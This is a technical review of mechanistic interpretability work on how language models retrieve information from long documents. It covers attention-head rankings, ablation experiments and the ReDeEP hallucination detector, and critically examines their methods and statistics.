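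Some heads may favour "Yuki" wherever they look, for example because the name is common. To cancel this effect, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N* tokens,

$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}, \qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. If *P* is the set of all answer steps in all correct trials, the head's score is the average difference:

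$$S_h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{t \in P} \left(\Phi_t^{+} - \Phi_t^{-}\right)$$

Gema and colleagues work through an example with made-up numbers of a typical size. The text has 3,000 tokens and the needle has 12, including the name of Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. The head's attention weight on "Kiasma" is 0.08, and this position adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". All 12 needle positions together add 4.7. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3, so a comparable span of 12 tokens adds

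$$\frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 \approx 0.23$$

The difference for this step is about 4.47. Most of the head's total contribution comes from outside the needle, but each needle token contributes about 20 times as much as a token elsewhere. The head's average score is 3.8 over 247 answer steps in 200 trials, and its contribution is positive in 188 of the trials.

Token matching is a special case of this method. The two rankings agree if a head writes the token it attends to and attends mainly to one position, and if the unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. A head that attends to "Tower" but writes "Yuki" does not meet the first condition.

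### Ablating the heads on NoLiMa

Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They ablated the top heads by replacing each head's query with its average, then ran 800 new trials on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, computed here as the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer in the same order.

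Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 without ablation. Since the reference is just a name, the model probably gave the right name in about four trials out of ten. The table shows its scores after ablation.

| Method for choosing heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

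With random heads ablated, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the heads found by token matching therefore had some effect, but only when many of them were ablated. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, five of the six models scored close to zero, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.077.

A score of zero means the model no longer gave the right name. It could have named another character, invented one or declined to answer, so the result is evidence that the model lost access to the needle, but not direct evidence that it hallucinated.

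### Is the result circular?

LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the right answer. To test whether this alone explains the harm from ablating them, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from outside the needle. Ablating these heads did no more harm than ablating random ones, which suggests that the harm depends on whether the contribution comes from the needle.

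This control is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, and removing such a head should do no harm. Second, the ablation changes only the query, after which the head attends roughly evenly to the whole text, so a head that raised the answer's logit slightly from many positions could keep doing so. Zeroing the outputs of the same heads would be a more direct test.

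The objection is also less serious than it sounds, because a retrieval head is supposed to use the needle to raise the right answer's logit. It would be better to check whether the heads also matter on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

### How much does attention alone explain?

Unlike token matching, LOCOS measures what a head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate these two changes, Gema and colleagues replaced each contribution $\phi_{t,j}$ with the attention weight $a_{t,j}$ and kept the comparison.

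Ablating 50 heads chosen by this attention-only ranking left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, about halfway between the scores for token matching and LOCOS. Much of the improvement over token matching therefore came from comparing the needle with other text. Qwen3-32B scored 0.346 with the attention-only ranking and 0.077 with LOCOS. LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, while the two methods were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1.

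On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed. Ablating 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118 with the attention-only ranking but only to 0.369 with LOCOS. One possible reason is that LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, and later layers may transform what the head wrote. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer to the final output. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads but made the ranking worse when they ablated few. They conclude that measuring only direct effects does not fully explain the reversal. For this model, where a head attends is a better guide to its importance than any linear estimate they tried of what it writes.

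The LOCOS ranking is also more reliable for a group of heads than for individual ones. In two models, Gema and colleagues took each head's output from a run with the needle, inserted it into a run without a usable needle, and ranked the heads by how much this favoured the right answer. Only two of the top ten heads in this second ranking were also in the LOCOS top ten for Qwen3-8B, and only three for Gemma-3-12B. Some heads may matter only in combination, and others may act through later feed-forward layers, which LOCOS cannot detect.

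### Recall, arithmetic and other long texts

Ablating the LOCOS heads left performance close to normal on short questions about which country a city belongs to, popular trivia, and sums such as 47 + 23. To compare methods, Gema and colleagues subtracted the relative loss on these questions from the relative loss on NoLiMa. A difference of 1 would mean that the model had lost all retrieval but no recall or arithmetic. LOCOS had the highest peak difference in all six models.

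The models therefore still worked, but the comparison may exaggerate how specific the heads are to retrieval. Making a head attend evenly to all tokens probably has a much milder effect on a short question than on a long document. Each token in a dozen still gets a twelfth of the head's attention, but when there are 5,000 tokens, the needle gets very little.

Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads they had selected using NoLiMa and tested the models on ordinary needle tests. Scores fell in five of the six models, though always less steeply than on NoLiMa. Many of these heads evidently also help with literal copying, so they are not a separate system for paraphrased information.

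Ablating LOCOS heads also lowered scores on two benchmarks with other kinds of question. MuSiQue requires facts from several passages. BABILong requires the model to track events. For example, Daniel picks up a football and walks to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. The text mentions many places, so copying a place name is not enough. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

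The other models gave mixed results. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in accuracy in six, and a drop of at least 0.10 in eight. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 in only one. On MuSiQue, ablating token-matching heads lowered accuracy more than ablating LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1, perhaps because combining facts involves a lot of literal copying. On BABILong, ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in all six models, while ablating token-matching heads slightly raised it in three.

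These results are stronger evidence against the circularity objection than the heads with negative scores, because the texts, questions and answers all differ. They also show that neither ranking identifies the most important heads for every task.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found separate evidence that models copy exact tokens and meanings through different heads. They used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the second appearance of a word and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. If this made the word's second token, "ax", more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens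 and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings shared few of their top heads. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the word's first token and its concept heads to the last token, where earlier layers could already have gathered information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group by replacing its outputs with their averages. They gave the models a list of ten words and a second list to complete, such as the words' translations or synonyms. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. Ablating token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but largely preserved its performance on the meaning-based tasks. Models could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either group is enough. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly,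 but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences that it would otherwise have copied. In one example it kept the main point but left out a remark that the writer had enjoyed rereading some comments. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form. A model that can no longer copy exactly may therefore still have the meaning and express it in other words, rather than invent something. However, the tasks involve copying or translating text that the model can easily locate, so they do not test how it uses a question to find a passage.

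### Active heads change during generation

LOCOS and token matching both average over many trials to produce a fixed list of heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads met the token-matching test at each step. They used a random string of characters as the needle, which the model could not have learned in training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of nearly eight. Over all steps, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads at neighbouring steps using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 0.28, so the active set changed a lot from one token to the next. In the other four models, the average ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

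Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the heads that scored highest on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100. They take this drop as evidence that even a longer list misses most of the active heads.

Their figures suggest instead that a list of 20 heads misses many of those active at a given moment, while a list of 100 includes nearly all of them, along with many that are idle. The similarity between 13 active heads and a list of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. Multiplying the average similarity by the length of the list gives a minimum for the average number of heads in common. For Llama-3.1-8B, this minimum is about seven of the 13 for the top 20 and more than 12 of the 13 for the top 100. Assuming that the average similarity and the average number of active heads cover the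 same steps, at least 89% of active heads were in the top 100 in all five models.

Lin and colleagues also tested a mask that changes at each step. For each token, they ran the model normally, noted the active heads, discarded the token and generated it again with those heads masked. In Llama-3.1-8B this ruined retrieval at almost every text length and needle position, while masking an equal number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. Some of this difference is expected because some heads on the fixed list are idle at each step, so masking heads from that list removes fewer of the heads in use.

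When Lin and colleagues masked the active heads, other heads became active. Once they had masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the newly active heads came from the fixed top 20, measured at the step in each trial with the most such heads. Accuracy on an exact-match test still fell from 1.0 to zero when they masked 20 active heads.

Self-repair is one reason masking a short fixed list of heads can understate how much a model uses the document. The list may also leave out the heads that matter for a particular token.

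Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. For this dataset, they defined retrieval as the share of a head's attention on the supporting facts, excluding attention to the first tokens and to recent text. The active heads again changed during generation, and masking them did more harm than masking a fixed list of heads.

A practical test hid the documents and used five heads to choose which parts the model could see. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.559 when the heads were chosen again at each step, compared with 0.510 when they were fixed. In Llama-3.2-3B, fixed heads did better, scoring 0.539 against 0.499. With ten heads, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.388 with heads chosen at each step, 0.377 with fixed heads and 0.381 with random heads that changed at each step. So far, choosing heads at each step has been more useful for understanding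 the mechanism than for improving answers.

### Why remove what a head writes?

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied where heads attend and what they write in models that answer questions about several images. A typical question is whether the image that contains a sofa also contains a bottle, so the model first has to find the image with the sofa.

Researchers ranked pointer heads by how much more attention each gave to the right image than to the others. To rank writer heads, they trained a small classifier on each head's output and tested whether it could pick the right image from 1,200 candidates. In four models with 1,152 heads each, only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads, compared with about nine if the rankings were unrelated. Among heads that pointed about equally well, classifiers trained on the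 best writers were roughly four times as accurate as those trained on the worst.

Park and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while the model read the part of the question that identifies the image. Removing heads that were both pointers and writers had the most consistent effect. Removing heads that were only writers did about as much harm as removing random heads, so a classifier can find information in a head's output that the model does not seem to use. Removing heads that were only pointers had a smaller effect on average, but this varied by model. In InternVL3.5-8B, removing 25 or more could do as much damage as removing heads that were both, while in Qwen3-VL-8B it hardly mattered.

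The contrast was clearer in a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With up to ten images, removing five heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing five heads from either of the other groups made a difference of less than two points. However, with two images, removing 30 pointer-only heads lowered accuracy by about 13 points more than removing random heads.

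The models also sometimes answered wrongly when a pointer head picked out the right image. With ten images, the best pointer head in each of the four main models picked out the right one 79% to 84% of the time, but the models answered only 66% to 68% of questions correctly. So the head was right and the answer wrong in at least a tenth of cases.

This is why Park and colleagues prefer to remove a head's output instead of disturbing its query. Disturbing the query leaves intact any part of the head's contribution that hardly depends on where it attends. Zeroing the output tests whether the model depends on what the head writes, whereas Gema and colleagues' method tests only whether the model depends on the head searching for content relevant to the question.

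## How can reading from the document be separated from remembering?

Masking shows what a model can no longer do without certain heads, but explaining an error in an unmodified model also requires estimating how much of the answer came from the document and how much from memory. Sun and colleagues built ReDeEP to do this. It scores each attention head on how much it uses the document and each feed-forward layer on how much parametric knowledge it adds, then combines the scores to predict whether an answer contains a hallucination.

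A model can answer correctly from a document that contradicts its memory. In one example, Llama-2-70B was asked how many grams of lunar samples China's Chang'e 6 mission brought back. It would answer 1,731 grams from memory, but it answered correctly when given a document with the figure of 1,935.3 grams. In the ultrasound example, the model remembered weeks 24 to 32 as the best range for pictures, so its answer of 20 to 32 matched neither its memory nor the document's best range.

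### Finding copying heads from their weights

To find copying heads (those that raise the logits of the tokens they attend to) without running the model, Elhage and colleagues combine a head's OV matrix with the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix:

$$M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

Each row of *M* stands for a token the head might attend to, and each column for a token whose logit changes as a result. The diagonal therefore contains each token's effect on its own logit. This calculation leaves out whatever earlier layers have added to the token's vector.

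Elhage and colleagues summarise the matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mix of tokens that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. The mix might be a single word with different capitalisations, or a broad group such as plural words. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues is probably copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

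*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reduces the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ to one number:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The table shows four heads, using invented numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens.

| Head | Attending to "Taiwan" adds | Attending to "Germany" adds | Eigenvalues | Ratio | Sum |
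|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Taiwan +3, Germany +1 | Taiwan +1, Germany +3 | 4 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | Taiwan +1, Germany +3 | Taiwan +3, Germany +1 | 4 and −2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| C | Taiwan −3, Germany −1 | Taiwan −1, Germany −3 | −4 and −2 | −1 | −6 |
| D | Taiwan +4, Germany −1 | Taiwan +5, Germany −1 | 2.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

Head A copies, head B mostly favours the other country, and head C suppresses what it attends to. Head D's eigenvalues are all positive, yet attending to "Germany" makes "Germany" less likely. Elhage and colleagues warn about such exceptions, and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, that a head copies on average.

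Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so *M* has about a billion entries. Sun and colleagues avoid computing its eigenvalues by using the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. They refine this with Gershgorin's circle theorem, by which every eigenvalue lies within a disc centred on some diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. They count the disc edges that are statistical outliers, then rank the heads by this count (fewest first) and by the size of the trace (largest first). The sum of the two ranks is the copying-head score.

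The refinement probably adds little, because each disc's radius is a sum of tens of thousands of entries, so the discs will usually be too wide to determine an eigenvalue's sign. It is also unnecessary, because a head in Llama-2-7B passes everything through 128 dimensions. *M* therefore has at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues, which one can compute exactly from a 128-by-128 matrix.

A more serious problem is that Sun and colleagues, by their description, rank heads by the absolute value of the trace, so a list of copying heads made this way could include heads that do the opposite. In the table, heads A and C would rank equally.

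### Scoring what comes from the document

The copying-head score is a fixed property of a head. The external context score varies with the answer. For each token of an answer and each head, Sun and colleagues take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention. They average the final-layer vectors of these tokens and compare the average with the final-layer vector $x_n^L$ of the answer token:

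$$E_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n^L \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L$$

Here *I* is the set of most-attended tokens for head *h* in layer *l*. The formula is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A head's score for the whole answer is the average of its scores for the answer's tokens.

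Take a document of 20 tokens, so that *I* contains two, and suppose that vectors have only two dimensions. All the numbers here are invented. If the two attended tokens have the vectors (4, 1) and (2, 3), their average is (3, 2). An answer token with the vector (2, 1) gets a score of

$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{\sqrt{13} \times \sqrt{5}} \approx 0.99$$

An answer token with the vector (−1, 2) scores only 0.12, although the head attended to the same words. A low score can therefore mean either that the head attended to the wrong words or that it attended to the right ones and the model wrote something else.

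The score does not use the head's output, so two heads that attend to the same tokens get the same score, even if one copies them and the other suppresses them. It also does not measure how much attention the head gives the document overall. A head that gives almost all its attention to the first token of the input is still scored on the 10% of document tokens it attends to most.

### Scoring what comes from memory

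The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens just before and just after the layer, which gives two probability distributions over the next token, *p* and *q*. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero if they are identical:

$$P_n^l = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}, \qquad m_v = \frac{p_v + q_v}{2}$$

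The sums run over every token *v* in the vocabulary. As before, the score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose that the model is about to give the weight of the lunar samples and that only two answers are possible. Before the layer, it gives the document's figure a probability of 0.8 and the remembered figure 0.2. After the layer, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The averages $m_v$ are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is

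$$\frac{1}{2}(0.092) + \frac{1}{2}(0.081) \approx 0.086$$

If the layer had instead moved the document's figure from 0.4 to 0.8, the score would be the same, because the divergence is symmetric and measures the size of the change but not its direction. A layer that helps the model settle on what the document says scores as high as one that overrides the document. Calling the result parametric knowledge assumes that whatever a feed-forward layer adds comes from memory.

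Sun and colleagues describe both scores as inexact proxies, but still argue for measuring the use of the document and of memory separately, because detectors that rely on only one kind of signal tend to mix up the two. For example, a detector that reads a model's hidden states uses them as evidence of the model's stored knowledge, but the document has already changed those states. ReDeEP puts both scores into one equation, so that each can account for part of the difference between faithful and unfaithful answers. The separation is only as good as the scores, and the external context score uses final-layer vectors, which already contain what the feed-forward layers added.

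### How faithful and unfaithful answers differ

Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the training part of RAGTruth, comparing answers that annotators had marked as containing a hallucination with those that had none. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average external context score was higher for faithful answers. Across all answers, a higher score was also associated with a lower chance of hallucination for most heads.

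The difference is surprisingly uniform across heads, given that only about 5% of them passed Wu and colleagues' threshold for retrieval. This may be partly because every head's score uses the same vector for the answer token. If the model writes something unlike anything in the document, nearly all the scores fall, including those of heads that had no part in the answer. The two groups of answers also respond to different prompts, so the same pattern would appear if one of RAGTruth's three tasks produced both more hallucinations and lower scores.

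Across heads, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap between a head's scores on faithful and unfaithful answers, and at 0.46 with how strongly the head's score was linked to hallucination. Heads whose scores track hallucination therefore tend to be copying heads, but copying accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation between heads (0.46 squared is 0.21).

Parametric knowledge scores were higher on average for unfaithful answers, most clearly in the later layers. Sun and colleagues use the name Knowledge FFNs for the late feed-forward layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination. They conclude that these layers cause errors by adding too much from memory, and cite research in which a model's earlier layers already had the right answer and later ones could disturb it. But they selected the layers for their correlation with hallucination, which cannot confirm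 the explanation implied by the name. *FACTUM*, which studies false citations, disputes the idea that hallucination is simply over-reliance on parametric knowledge.

Another comparison makes the scores harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues took the questions the model had answered faithfully and had it answer them again without documents. GPT-4o judged which new answers matched the originals, to identify the answers the model already knew. In those cases, the original answers had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than the hallucinated answers did.

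Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account, since the model used the document more and its memory less when it answered well. Still, it is odd that a measure of parametric knowledge is low exactly where the model has the relevant knowledge. Perhaps the document and memory agreed, so the prediction was settled early and later layers had little to change. A high score would then indicate uncertainty or conflict, not how much the model remembered. Distinguishing between these interpretations would also require scores for faithful answers that the model could not have given from memory, which this comparison leaves out.

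### Disturbing the heads and amplifying the layers

Sun and colleagues tested whether these components affect the answer by intervening on both, using only prompts with faithful answers. They replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of the top five Knowledge FFNs by ten. As controls, they used the nearest other heads in the same layers and the nearest feed-forward layers in adjacent positions.

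They did not have the model write new answers and count the hallucinations. They measured the change in its loss on the faithful answers that already existed. For an answer with tokens $r_1$ to $r_T$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(r_t)$$

where $p(r_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. A rise of 0.2, to take an invented figure, would mean that the typical token now has about 82% of its former probability.

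Both interventions raised the loss significantly more than their controls did. The head result is good evidence that the selected heads matter more for producing faithful answers than other heads in the same layers.

A higher loss on a faithful answer does not show that the model would have hallucinated without these heads, because the lost probability could have gone to a paraphrase, a refusal or nonsense as easily as to an invented fact. Measuring the loss on a hallucinated answer to the same prompt would have helped, since a fall there would show that probability had moved towards the error. Copying heads can also copy from the question or from the answer so far, and random attention disrupts that too, so some of the rise in loss may have nothing to do with the document.

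The result for feed-forward layers is weaker evidence about memory. A tenfold increase is far beyond anything that happens in normal use, and applying it to any layer that strongly affects the output will change the prediction a lot, whatever that layer contributes. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to these five layers, but it can't show that they add remembered knowledge, or that they add too much of it when an unmodified model makes a mistake.

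Sun and colleagues also removed feed-forward layers from Llama-2-7B one at a time and measured how strongly the model was biased towards its remembered answers. They tested it on 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering datasets. The table shows the bias in percent.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Layer 1 removed | Layer 16 removed | Layer 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44 | 1.33 | −1.61 | 0.52 |
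| SQuAD | 5.10 | 3.30 | 2.18 | 1.24 |
| Natural Questions | 4.45 | – | 2.16 | 2.55 |

Removing a middle or late layer reduced the bias more than removing the first layer, which fits the view that later layers contribute more parametric knowledge. Removing a layer is a more natural test than multiplying outputs by ten, because it tests whether less of a component leads to less reliance on memory. But the bias was already small before the removal, and the figures do not show how accurate the damaged models were. A model that has lost a layer might give the remembered answer less often because it gives more bad answers in general. On Natural Questions, the bias after removing layer 1 was undefined because the formula would have divided by zero.

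### The right passage and the wrong answer

A low external context score can mean either that the heads did not attend to the relevant passage or that the model did not use it. To find out which was more common, Sun and colleagues examined RAGTruth answers in which Llama-2-7B-Chat had hallucinated. They split each document into short spans and found the one that received the highest average attention while the model wrote the hallucinated words.

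GPT-4o then judged whether the model had attended to the right place. Its prompt contained the document, the question, the answer, the hallucinated words, the type of error, the reason for the annotation and the most-attended span, and asked whether that span could be evidence of a conflict in the answer. GPT-4o judged that it could in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads usually attend to the right part of the document and that the model loses the information afterwards.

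If that claim is right, most ordinary hallucinations differ from those that masking produces. A masked head delivers nothing from the document, but here the heads seem to have found the passage. These hallucinations also differ from Wu and colleagues' examples, in which retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the input when the model made something up.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues choose the span of the document that receives the most attention, even if the heads attend mostly to the first token of the input. The relevant span could therefore rank first while receiving very little attention. Sun and colleagues also describe the attention in general terms, not separately for copying heads.

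A head can attend to the right span without attending to the right words in it. In the ultrasound example, both ranges appear in the same sentence. A head could read that sentence and copy "20 and 32" instead of "24 and 30", and GPT-4o would still find that the span reveals the conflict. The model would then have read the wrong numbers, rather than lost the right ones after reading. In a conference talk on the work, Sun and colleagues mention a case where the document has a per mille sign (‰) and the model writes a percent sign. That case fits their explanation better, because the model evidently found the right figure and got one symbol wrong.

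The wording of the prompt also affects the result. A span can reveal a conflict only if the document contradicts the answer, but most hallucinations in RAGTruth are baseless additions, so there may be no relevant passage to attend to. GPT-4o could see the whole document and the annotator's reason, so its answer may not have depended on the span alone. The 77.5% figure is also hard to interpret without the same figure for randomly chosen spans, since many spans might pass in a short document about one topic.

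The published version of the paper adds a second check that avoids some of these problems. Sun and colleagues took faithful answers that other models had given to the same prompts and asked GPT-4o whether the most-attended span included relevant information from those answers. They left out cases with above-average parametric knowledge scores to limit the influence of memory. GPT-4o judged that the span included relevant information in 65.2% of the remaining cases. This supports the view that heads often attend to the right passage, although in about a third of cases they apparently did not. This check also lacks a comparison with random spans.

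### Could copy suppression explain the loss?

If the model does lose information after reading it, something must prevent that information from reaching the output. Sun and colleagues suggest that copy-suppression heads might be responsible. They take the idea from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero.

McDougall and colleagues explain this head with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it already appears in the text. The head's QK circuit responds to this prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

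The weights give strong evidence of copy suppression. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. Head C in the table of invented heads shows this pattern. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with those of the original. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect, on a scale where removing the head's direct contribution counts as 0%.

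One head in GPT-2 discourages copying. This generally improves the model's predictions, because models are often too confident that a word will be repeated. When a model answers from a source document, though, the right answer often repeats words from that document. A head like this might then suppress a correct word, and the model would write its next most likely word instead, perhaps from memory.

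The suggestion is plausible but untested. McDougall and colleagues explain the head's role in GPT-2 small, but not exactly when or how strongly it suppresses a token. Sun and colleagues did not look for such heads in Llama-2-7B. A direct test would be to find heads in Llama-2-7B that lower the logits of tokens they attend to, switch them off in cases where the model had hallucinated, and see whether it then gave the document's answer.

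If suppression heads are present, they also complicate the measurements in ReDeEP. A suppression head attends to the right word and lowers its logit, so the check with GPT-4o would count it as attending to the right passage. It could also appear on the list of copying heads, because its trace is large and negative.

Suppression also affects masking experiments, because it is one cause of self-repair. When researchers ablate a head that copies a word, suppression heads have less to suppress, so their negative effect shrinks, which partly offsets the ablation. McDougall and colleagues measured this with sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a shop, Mary hands a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should name John as the recipient. After they ablated the three main heads that copy the name, reduced suppression by two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

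### Combining the scores into a detector

ReDeEP predicts hallucinations by adding up the parametric knowledge scores of selected layers *F* and subtracting the external context scores of selected heads *A*:

$$H(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r}\left(\alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^l \; - \; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{l,h}\right)$$

A higher result means the answer *r* is more likely to contain a hallucination. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. Because the formula scores each token, Sun and colleagues also use it to intervene while the model generates an answer, in a correction method called AARF.

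They fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and searched for the best $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The scores presumably have to be rescaled first, since external context scores are typically around 0.2 and parametric knowledge scores a few millionths.

A second version works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the document chunk to which a head attends most. The external context score is the similarity between the two chunks, measured with a separate embedding model, which turns passages into vectors that represent their meaning. This score doesn't use the vectors of the model that wrote the answer, so it is partly a general check for overlap in meaning, with attention used to choose which passages to compare.

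Sun and colleagues call the selected heads copying heads, but they chose them by how well each head's external context score correlated with hallucination on validation data. The detector's accuracy therefore does not test whether copying heads in particular matter. For RAGTruth, the token version used one head and ten feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. Selecting 30 layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers are responsible. But accuracy changed little when these numbers were varied, so they may be weak evidence about how many layers are responsible.

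The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one. Dolly (AC) is a smaller set of questions and summaries with accurate source texts. Sun and colleagues had annotators label the answers from Llama-3-8B, which the original RAGTruth does not include.

| Dataset and model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
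| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 (SEP) |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 (SAPLMA) |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 (TruLens) |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 (EigenScore) |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 (TruLens) |

RAGAS and TruLens have another language model compare the answer with the document. SEP and SAPLMA train a classifier on the model's internal states, and EigenScore measures how consistent those states are in meaning. The chunk version of ReDeEP beat the best of these methods in every comparison, but the token version scored below it on Dolly (AC) for two of the three models.

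On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's lead in AUROC for the two Llama-2 models was only about 0.016. With some 450 test answers per model, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so this lead could be due to chance. The leads on Dolly (AC) were mostly larger, but that set appears to have only about 100 answers per model, which roughly doubles the standard error. ReDeEP is more clearly ahead in speed when compared with methods that call another language model. For Llama-2-7B, it took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per answer, while RAGAS took about four seconds.

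Sun and colleagues also tested each score alone. On RAGTruth, the external context score did better than the parametric knowledge score for every model. With the token version on Llama-2-7B, the external context score reached an AUROC of 0.723 alone, the parametric knowledge score reached 0.695, and the two together reached 0.733. Adding the parametric knowledge score made more difference in the chunk version, where it raised the AUROC for Llama-2-13B from 0.723 to 0.824. On Dolly (AC), the parametric knowledge score sometimes did better. With the chunk version on Llama-3-8B, it reached 0.733 alone, compared with 0.617 for the external context score and 0.735 for the two together, so nearly all the detector's accuracy there came from the feed-forward layers.

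## Do the separated scores measure reading and remembering?

ReDeEP's scores can predict hallucinations in RAGTruth without measuring how much a model took from the document or from memory. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and hallucinations are much more common in one of them. For Llama-2-7B, they appear in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the news summaries. A detector that only identified business descriptions would therefore predict hallucinations better than chance.

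In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. For Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for the token version of ReDeEP. They also calculated ReDeEP's AUROC within each task.

| Model | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All together |
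|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
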